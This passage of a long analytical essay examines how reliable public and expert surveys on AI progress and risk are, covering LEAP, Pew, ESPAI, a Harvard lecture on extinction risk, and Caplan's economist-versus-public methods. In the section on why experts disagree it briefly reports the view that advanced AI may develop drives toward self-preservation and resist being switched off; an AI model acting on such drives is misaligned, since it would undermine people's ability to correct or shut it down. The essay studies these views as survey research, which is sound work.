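| Only positive or negative | 79% | 33% | 46 |

Leaving out people who were unsure barely changes the gap between the public and experts, and leaving out those who expected equal amounts of good and bad widens it. Some of the remaining answers may still come from people with no real opinion. If they chose at random, they would have pulled the public's figure towards the middle, and people with real opinions would be even more negative than the figure indicates.

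### Whether careless answers explain the gap in forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found no overall link between past accuracy and expected AI progress among the members of LEAP's public who had accuracy scores from earlier studies. This counts against carelessness as the cause of the gap. On individual questions, the correlations between accuracy and forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Several were statistically significant, but they pointed in different directions. Less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on driverless trips, drugs discovered with AI, AI's use of electricity and the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, while more accurate ones tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of AI companions.

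The experts' forecast for driverless trips was higher than the public's. Poor forecasters among the public gave slightly higher forecasts than the rest, so they were slightly closer to the experts. A public made up only of its better forecasters would probably have been further away. The superforecasters' median was lower than the public's, which is consistent with this.

The check tests for carelessness and poor judgement, but would not detect a lack of information that good and bad forecasters share. It also covers only people who had already taken part in the institute's studies, and they are unlikely to include the least attentive Americans.

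### Two samples of the public

Among members of the public, 42% of those surveyed by LEAP expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of those surveyed by Pew, although the two projects' experts nearly agreed. This 25-point difference between the two public samples is larger than the 15.5-point gap between LEAP's public and its experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

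Other polls show Americans growing more pessimistic, so the passage of time is an unlikely cause, but the answer options might explain some of the difference. Pew let people say that they were unsure or expected equal amounts of good and bad, and a survey without those options would get more positive answers. But even among the members of Pew's public who chose a side, only 33% were positive, well short of 42%. Excluding the same answers would raise the positive share of Pew's experts to 79%, and LEAP's experts were far below that. Unless LEAP sampled much more pessimistic experts, the options cannot be the main cause.

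The surveys also differed in what else they asked. LEAP asked about AI's effect on the country in a survey that also had people forecast when AI would match skilled professionals at almost all desk work. Thinking about such systems might make AI seem more useful or more alarming, and it is hard to say which without an experiment.

That leaves recruitment, which looks like the biggest cause. Pew samples at random, but LEAP first invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in the institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in research. This produced too few Republicans over 50 and too few people whose education ended with high school, so LEAP then sought out more of both. Murphy and colleagues also weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party.

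Weighting corrects for the traits on that list and for whatever goes along with them. It doesn't correct for other differences between, say, a 60-year-old Republican who fills in half-hour surveys about AI for $8 and one who never would. People who enjoy forecasting on a computer may well like AI more than their neighbours do. The superforecasters are weak evidence of this, since 69.8% of them expected a positive effect, a larger share than among the experts.

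Pew's public sample is the better guide to how Americans in general feel about AI. LEAP's sample is useful for learning what fairly patient non-specialists predict after reading a careful definition. If the people in LEAP's sample are also more impressed by AI than most Americans, LEAP understates the gap between the typical American's forecasts and the experts'. Asking a random sample like Pew's the same questions LEAP asked would show whether it does.

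### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a very unusual sample of the public. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They heard a 13-minute talk, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which the moderator raised objections, and then questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was 50% before the event, ten times the median of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, and 70% afterwards.

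The rise was smaller than those medians suggest. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median moved up one range from 40–60%, which counted as a rise of 20 points, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one. The ranges also hid small probabilities, because someone who thought the chance was 1 in 15 million had to choose "under 5%", which counted as 2.5%. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates.

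Nate Soares, one of the two authors, had a clear stake in the result. He gave the talk, co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The audience had come to hear the institute's case about extinction. Greg Kestin, the other author, moderated the conversation. Soares and Kestin acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. They also had no comparison group of people who answered twice without attending.

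The pattern within the audience is more informative than the median. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers also became more confident than anyone else. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really changed their minds, and some probably had. But an hour with one persuasive speaker can make people more confident of almost anything, and a good talk by an optimist might have moved the same newcomers the other way. In either case, their first answers cannot have been very firm.

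The event also shows how much survey results depend on who attends. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence. At Harvard itself, only about 40% of the undergraduates who answered a 2024 survey agreed with it.

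## How reliable expert surveys are as a benchmark

Expert survey results, like public ones, depend on who takes part and how the question is worded. Researchers choose which experts to invite, some of those experts respond, and the researchers combine the answers into a single number. Readers then compare the public's answers with that number, so a flaw at any stage can look like a mistake by the public.

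Besides LEAP, one widely quoted source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The two projects chose their experts quite differently.

### Drawing up the list

ESPAI defines experts by where they have published. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the people who had published the year before in six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

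Anyone can check a rule like that, but it selects only people who publish. The companies that build the most advanced AI publish less and less in these venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the organisers therefore think these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round.

LEAP's organisers started from the people a policymaker would be likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew their four groups of experts from sources such as citation rankings, the contributors to major models, well-funded AI companies and policy institutes. They also let invitees recommend others, which added 172 names. This method reaches people whom ESPAI misses, but it requires more judgement. For example, LEAP gives the four groups equal weight in its expert figures, and it is hard to say why economists should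 count for a quarter.

Neither list includes people who looked at AI early in their careers, decided it had little promise and chose another field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A better invitation can't fix this, because it wouldn't be sent to the people who chose other fields.

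### Who replies

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were asked but did not answer. LEAP's organisers could look for it because they had collected some facts about everyone on their original list. The table compares that list with the experts who completed the first survey.

| Trait | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
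| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good, and part of it regards AI as a threat to human survival. LEAP used a broad definition of membership, which included anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had funding from the movement. People who met this definition were twice as common among respondents as on the list, while lab staff were less than half as common.

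LEAP corrects for this by counting some answers more than others. If the traits were unrelated, a respondent tied to effective altruism would count as half a person (14 ÷ 28) and a lab employee as 2.25 people (18 ÷ 8). But the two traits overlap with each other and with others such as age and country, so LEAP uses raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the respondents roughly match the list on all of them.

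The weights hardly changed the results. That is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not produce LEAP's forecasts of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, which the first three surveys mostly did not cover. LEAP also does not apply the weights in its statistical comparisons of whole groups, such as the Cliff's delta of 0.16 between experts and the public.

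Reweighting works only if the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. Suppose that the lab employees who answer a question say 30%, the many who ignore it would have said 50%, and all the other experts say 20%. With lab staff at 18% of the list, the averages are:

- what the weighted survey reports: 0.18 × 30 + 0.82 × 20 = 21.8%
- what it would report if all lab staff held the silent group's view: 0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 20 = 25.4%

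Weighting cannot recover the missing 3.6 points, because the employees who didn't respond left no answers to weight. This could plausibly happen in a real survey. When Murphy and colleagues reported on LEAP, 57 of the 1,640 people it had listed from industry (about 3.5%) had completed a survey, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Still, in the example, even a large error about lab staff changes the overall figure only a little, because they make up less than a fifth of the list.

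### The dispute over ESPAI's respondents

Critics suspect a worse bias in ESPAI. Its best-known result is that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's links with effective altruism, and people who fear AI may have been keener to take part. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

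AI Impacts gave each respondent one of several wordings of its questions about extinction at random, so only a fraction of respondents answered each version. Some critics mistook this for people skipping the questions, but at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question. About 95% of those who answered anything also reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

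Grace's best argument is that people worried enough to seek out the survey can't be the reason for the 5% median. ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists were at most roughly a tenth of respondents. Those who had thought about it little or very little also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

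However, the lowest option on that scale was illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", and a probability from someone who chose it is hard to interpret. Some of these answers may be non-attitudes of the kind that Converse found among voters. Grace considers the related worry that researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny, but points out that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Most of these researchers therefore seem to have seen more than a negligible danger. The exact 5% deserves much less trust, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough estimates.

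Other known biases seem to have been small or to have made the results less alarming. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as the average invitee to take part, but 59% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did expected advanced AI sooner and rated the danger higher, so a fuller response from them would have made the results more alarming.

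AI Impacts also defends its 15% response rate by comparing it with the 4% it gives for O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They put their own rate at 7.6%. The difference lies in whom each side counts:

- people who started the survey: 7,595 ÷ 99,516 invited = 7.6%
- people whose answers entered the analysis: 4,260 ÷ 99,516 invited = 4.3%

ESPAI's 15% response rate counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is probably the fairer comparison. ESPAI's rate fell to 10% in 2024. In all these surveys, at least five out of six invited experts did not respond.

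### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks about "full automation of labor", meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is technically possible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

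In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Since jobs consist largely of tasks, these dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered each one.

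Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what caused the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. That last step seems a likely cause, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a late date. Some respondents may also think that there is more to an occupation than its tasks. Connacher Murphy made this point in reply to Bouchard, who had cited the gap as evidence of how much wording can change an answer.

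Answers to the same question also varied with its format. Half of the respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw medians for the question about tasks. The median respondent in the first group said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. In the second group, the median answer for 20 years ahead was 30%, and the median did not reach 50% until 40 years ahead. When both sets of answers were turned into curves, the chance reached 50% after 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

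These dates are now mostly of historical interest. The date for tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the newest one. The newest date for occupations was 2098, which still leaves a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The evidence can change even during a survey that stays open for only a few weeks. The evaluation group METR updated its benchmark of software tasks on 8 May 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting forecasts about that benchmark.

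ESPAI's extinction questions are less sensitive to wording, but they are not consistent either. The 2023 medians were:

| What the respondent gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

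The event in the last row is one way for the event in the first row to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts takes the similarity of the three answers as a sign that the result is robust, which is right if the claim is only that researchers did not dismiss the danger. But wording alone could account for a five-point gap between the public and experts on such a question. Changes in the median over time can also exaggerate shifts in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In the 2024 round, the median for the question in the first row doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

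### Turning many answers into one

Each ESPAI respondent who forecast a date supplied three points, such as the years in which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. A few enormous answers would distort a simple average of the years. For the full automation of labour, the mean time until a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

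Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but can produce a view that few people hold. Adamczewski found that estimates of the probability that all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100 formed a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average in the middle describes neither group.

Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median response instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski says the arguments for using the mean and the median are almost equally strong. The same survey can therefore yield an expert date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. A member of the public who said 2080 would be 33 years too late if judged against 2047 and 36 years too early if judged against 2116.

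LEAP's organisers publish the spread of expert opinion along with the middle, and they separate experts' own doubts from the disagreement between them. To see how, imagine two experts forecasting a percentage:

- Expert A thinks 10 and 30 equally likely. A's average is 20, and each possibility lies 10 away from it, so A's variance (the average squared distance) is 10² = 100.
- Expert B thinks 30 and 50 equally likely. B's average is 40 and B's variance is also 100.
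- The average uncertainty within experts is therefore 100.
- The two averages, 20 and 40, each lie 10 from their midpoint of 30, so the disagreement between experts is also 10² = 100.

The total variance is 200, half from each source. Calculating the variance of all four possibilities together (10, 30, 30 and 50) also gives 200, which confirms the sum. LEAP's actual split is very close to this example, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

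The part of the spread that is uncertainty shows only that experts find the future hard to foresee, but the part that is disagreement means some of them must be far off. LEAP asked its experts what share of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them expected more than half and another quarter expected less than 10%, so at least one of those groups will be badly wrong.

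The public's median forecast for the share of work hours that AI would assist with in 2030 was 10%, which is within the middle half of the experts' combined distribution (7.3% to 34.6%). The edges of that range depend on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to each expert's three estimates. They also found that disagreement among the experts made up more of the variance on this question for later years, rising from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

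### From answers to headlines

LEAP's worst mistake was in its reporting, which presented a predicted vote share of 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who took up the criticism, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Take someone who thinks that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so this person's best answer is the average of the two vote shares, weighted by how likely each is:

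0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should write 36% if they expect 90% of the panel to say it happened when it did, and 20% to say so when it didn't. With the same view of the panel, someone who wrote 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely, because 0.043 × 90 + 0.957 × 20 = 23. Nobody knows what the real respondents assumed about the panel, so nobody can convert their answers into probabilities.

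It is also unclear whether they answered the question as written. The question and its three scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and a superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. The institute corrected its description of the question, including in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the results. The corrected description is accurate, but we can't tell from it what people meant by their answers.

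The institute asked such an odd question because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, which allows LEAP to pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger also told titotal that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so one flawed question made little difference to them. titotal accepted that, but thought LEAP should also have asked for the probability directly and left that answer unscored. This seems right, since most readers wanted to know the probability.

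Other distortions arise after publication. Grace and colleagues gave ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations equal prominence, but Adamczewski found signs that the earlier date, which came from the tasks question, had circulated far more widely. Many readers have therefore seen only the figure that makes experts look most confident of rapid progress. A headline about the risk of "extinction" leaves out half of ESPAI's question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though it sees some evidence that the share was low.

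### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

A median also doesn't show why experts answered as they did. To investigate this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical concepts. The table shows average agreement with four of the statements on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

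| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its operators could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control were more worried. Much of the dispute over catastrophe therefore depends on whether future systems will behave like tools or like agents, and skill at building today's systems may not be enough to answer that question.

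The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would be a good place to start. But the experts who knew these concepts may have read about safety because they were already worried. Experts who don't know the term may also have considered whether a machine would resist being switched off. The safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts.

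The sample was small, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part. Fewer than a dozen participants were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was affiliated with. The averages in the table are therefore rough, but the differences between safety researchers and everyone else are large. On questions about catastrophe, an expert survey's result could depend heavily on how many safety researchers it includes.

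More knowledge would probably not produce a consensus among experts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, from universities and the companies building the most advanced AI, about systems that could take over AI research. Although the interviewees had unusually relevant knowledge, they were divided over whether AI that builds better AI would cause explosive growth in capabilities. ESPAI respondents had split over a similar argument in 2023, when 29% thought it likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

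### The right expert for the question

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in AI forecasting. A researcher who trains models is well placed to judge whether a system will soon write reliable code, but the number of work hours AI will assist with also depends on managers, regulators and habit, which economists study. Forecasting for every occupation requires some knowledge of what surgeons and retail salespeople do, and an AI researcher may know little more about that than anyone else. This could partly explain ESPAI's late date for occupations, although it is equally possible that respondents were careless about the date for tasks instead.

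In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and the few differences were rarely statistically significant. Perhaps they all follow the same news and benchmarks. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, LEAP could also have missed modest differences.

Where experts work seems to matter more for their attitudes. In Pew's survey, 39% of company experts distrusted AI companies, compared with 60% of academics. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert sample, so the overall figure depends on how many experts from each group replied. It would be about 43% with four company experts for every academic, and about 56% with four academics for every company expert.

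Salaries may partly explain why company experts trust AI companies more. These experts also see more of what their firms do, and people who distrust AI companies are less likely to work for one. Pew's figures can't separate these explanations, but they do show that experts differ in their views of AI companies.

There is less evidence that employment distorts forecasts, since LEAP's industry staff expected about as much progress as its other experts. Paying for accuracy may help, because it gives employees a reason to report what they believe instead of their company's position. But Murphy and colleagues report that some company leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of LEAP's experts expected. A survey can't show whether those dates came from inside information or from the need to raise money.

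Survey organisers, too, have funders and convictions. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Grace argues that AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders, since money for this kind of work has been easy to find and much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanted results, but the organisers' interests are more likely to show in their choice of questions.

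A group that worries about extinction will ask researchers how likely it is. O'Donovan and colleagues, who think that public debate dwells too much on speculative dangers, asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risks, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. The same researcher could sincerely give extinction a 5% chance in one survey and name misinformation in the other. A journalist who saw only one of these surveys would report either that experts fear for humanity's survival or that they hardly think about it, depending on the survey.

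## How economists test whether the public is mistaken

Economists have disagreed with the public about trade, immigration and machinery since Adam Smith, and most have assumed that the public was wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan (2002) tested that assumption in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*. He examined whether economists disagree with the public because of their knowledge or because of their high pay, secure jobs and political views, a question that also applies to AI experts.

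Caplan used the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy (SAEE), which the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran in the summer of 1996. According to Caplan's *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (2001), interviewers telephoned 1,510 randomly dialled members of the public and 250 economists. The economists were a random sample of members of the American Economic Association who had a doctorate, worked full time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Both groups heard the same questions in the same months, so differences in wording could not have caused the gap.

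Eighteen of the 37 questions each gave a possible reason why the economy was not doing better. Respondents rated it as no reason at all (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2). The table shows the average scores for five of these questions, with Caplan's estimates of how an informed public would score them.

| Suggested reason | Public | Economists | Informed public | Share of the gap that remains |
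|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 89% |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 91% |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 84% |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 90% |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 70% |

Economists hardly worried about the first three. They usually argue that trade, immigration and machines let a country produce more, and that people who lose their jobs eventually find other useful work. But economists and the public both saw inadequate education and job training as a serious problem.

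### The informed-public estimate

If economists were relaxed about outsourcing only because they were rich or conservative, other rich people or other conservatives should have been relaxed about it too. Caplan could check both explanations because the survey recorded each person's income, income growth, job security, party, ideology, education, age, sex and race.

He pooled the two groups and ran a regression for each question. A regression estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the answer when the other traits stay fixed. In outline:

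answer = constant + a × economist + b × education + c × income + d × job security + e × party + f × ideology + …

"Economist" equals 1 for an economist and 0 for anyone else. The number a is therefore the difference between an economist and a non-economist with the same education, income, politics and so on.

The informed-public estimate is what the public would believe if it had expert knowledge but kept its own income, politics and other traits. To compute it, Caplan took the average member of the public, switched "economist" from 0 to 1, and raised education to the economists' level. Education ran from 1 to 7, with a public average of 4.54, and every economist scored 7. On jobs going overseas, each step of education lowered the answer by 0.05 and being an economist lowered it by 0.87:

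1.59 − (7 − 4.54) × 0.05 − 0.87 = 0.60

An average American who had a doctorate in economics, but whose pay, job worries and politics stayed the same, would be expected to score 0.60, while the economists scored 0.48. The economists' personal circumstances therefore account for only 0.12 of the gap of 1.11.

Caplan concluded that, across the whole survey, self-interest and ideology could explain at most 20% of the gap between economists and the public. He attributed the rest to the economists' greater knowledge, and inferred that when they disagreed, the public was usually wrong.

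The method can also clear the public of error. When the survey asked about the current state of the economy, on a scale from 0 (depression) to 4 (rapid growth), the public averaged 2.59, economists 3.10, and the informed public 2.73. The controls account for nearly three-quarters of the gap between the public and economists. Non-economists with secure jobs and rising incomes saw the economy much as economists did.

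Caplan found little support for the popular suspicions that income or ideology explains why economists disagree with the public. Being an economist made a significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. Income did so on only four of those, and on three of the four, richer people thought less like economists. Controlling for ideology and party did not shrink the gap between economists and the public, and if anything widened it slightly. Economists placed themselves a little to the left of the public on average. They worried less about high profits than very conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration than very liberal Democrats did. Ideology did divide economists from one another on taxes, regulation and executive pay, Caplan writes in a passage reproduced in *The SAEE*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

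### What being an economist measures

The regression includes a variable for being an economist but no measure of economic knowledge. That variable captures everything economists share that the survey didn't ask about. This surely includes knowledge, but also the assumptions they learned from their teachers and whatever attracted them to economics.

Several critics made versions of this point, and Caplan (2008) responded in *Reply to My Critics*. David Colander argued that any expert frames a complicated issue in a particular way and gives an answer that is correct only within that frame. Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore argued that economists conform to their peers' views like everyone else. Placing economists on a scale from liberal to conservative would detect neither problem, since a liberal and a conservative economist may have learned from the same textbook.

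Caplan agreed that checking other frames is prudent, but asked why anyone would consult an economist, as Colander said he himself would, if no frame were better than another. He answered the charge of herding by saying that he had always called the consensus fallible. Both replies are reasonable defences of listening to economists, but neither shows that the controls have removed the effects of economists' shared training.

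His better evidence comes from people who never trained as economists. Education and being an economist both had a significant effect on answers to 21 questions, and on 19 of these, education moved answers in the same direction as being an economist did. Engineers and nurses have not spent years among economists, so the profession's culture is less likely to explain their answers. But people whose incomes had recently risen also thought more like economists, on all 14 questions where this mattered. A pay rise does not teach people economics, so a trait can bring people's views closer to the experts' without making them better informed.

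Selection into the profession is a harder objection to answer. Caplan compared economists with non-economists and did not follow the same people through a degree. If people who already like markets are more likely to study economics, some of the difference that the regression attributes to knowledge was there before they studied it. Adding more controls for income would not help. Researchers would have to follow students through their courses, and ideally compare them with similar applicants who were not admitted.

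Political scientists have a related method that measures knowledge with factual quiz questions about politics. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and separately Scott Althaus, used it to estimate how opinion would change if everybody were well informed but otherwise the same. A quiz score is a better measure of knowledge than a job title, but people who follow politics closely may differ from other people in ways that surveys don't record, so selection is still a problem.

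Arjo Klamer asked how a consensus of American economists could be the benchmark of truth when Dutch economists disagree with some of it. Caplan replied that a consensus creates only a presumption, which dissenters must overcome with arguments. He included himself, since he rejects most economists' view that voters are rational. He advises deferring to experts on fairly easy questions where they agree, and discounting all predictions where they disagree.

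Under that advice, AI experts have less authority than economists had in 1996. The economists agreed almost unanimously that more technology in the workplace was good for the economy, with an average score of 1.98 out of 2. Pew's AI experts agreed far less about whether AI would be good for the country.

### Other readings of the same gap

Even if economists are right, the public may be uninformed rather than irrational. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), Jeffrey Friedman doubted that many people had come across the arguments against their economic misconceptions. Someone who has never heard the case for free trade hasn't irrationally rejected it. Caplan thinks such a person should have no opinion, and blames them for holding one. Ignorance and irrationality would produce the same gap in the survey, so the regression can't distinguish between them.

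The public may also use stronger words than economists. Paul Quirk noticed that ordinary citizens rated almost every suggested problem as more important than economists did. For example, the public gave excessive regulation of business a higher average score. But economists ranked it fifth among the 18 problems and the public ranked it sixteenth, so it is unclear which group worried about it more. Caplan accepted that this example fits Quirk's explanation well.

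Strong language can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also disagreed about which problems were the biggest. If the public had only added the same amount to every score, the groups' ratings would be perfectly correlated. In the blog post *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, Caplan found a correlation of only 0.30.

Donald Wittman suggested that some of these beliefs are excuses. Perhaps people who dislike immigrants say that immigration harms the economy because that sounds better than admitting the dislike. Caplan tested this with another survey. He regressed people's preferred level of immigration on their ideology and on what they thought immigration did to economic growth. Beliefs about growth mattered far more. Adding them cut the coefficient on ideology from 0.066 to 0.043, and Caplan wrote that it was no longer statistically significant. But his endnote gives the coefficient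 a t-statistic of 3.16, well above the usual threshold of about 2, so ideology still had some effect. Ideology is also a poor measure of dislike for foreigners. The test therefore does not rule out that Wittman is right about some people.

Foreign aid is a much clearer case, because budget figures establish the public's error without relying on economists' opinions. A survey published by the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard in 1995 listed six areas of federal spending and asked people to pick the two largest. Foreign aid was the most popular answer, chosen by 41%, though it made up 1.2% of the 1993 budget. People who think that aid takes a large part of the budget will naturally think that it holds back the economy, and on that question the public clearly disagrees with economists.

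### Telling people what the experts think

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 policy questions to 41 economists at leading universities and, in simpler words, to national samples of about 1,000 households. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 30 points when they kept only members of the public who were Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets, and so had general attitudes similar to the economists'. Like Caplan, they found that matching the two groups removes little of the gap.

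The gap also tended to be wider where economists agreed more with each other, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Economists were divided on school vouchers, and their answers differed from the public's by 5 points. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93% of economists and 23% of the public thought it would. Economists' greater knowledge would explain this pattern well, since they would know most about the questions they had settled.

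To test that explanation, Sapienza and Zingales told a new sample, before three of the questions, that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer. The share of the public giving the experts' answer changed as follows:

- a carbon tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions: from 23% to 26%
- the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made US citizens better off on average: from 46% to 51%
- it is hard to predict stock prices: from 55% to 42%

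With samples of this size, a 3-point change could easily be chance, and a 5-point change is borderline. The 13-point move away from the experts is too large to be chance.

Sapienza and Zingales concluded that superior knowledge did not seem to justify the gap between experts and the public, but their experiment cannot show this. A person who hears that experts agree has not learned why they agree. Caplan's estimate is about somebody who has spent years learning why, so the two results are compatible.

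Support for a policy can fall sharply when people are given a reason against it. In a 1996 Gallup poll that Caplan cites, 81% of respondents favoured a higher minimum wage, but only 40% did when asked to suppose that it would leave fewer jobs for low-paid workers. They might not have believed an economist who predicted this, though.

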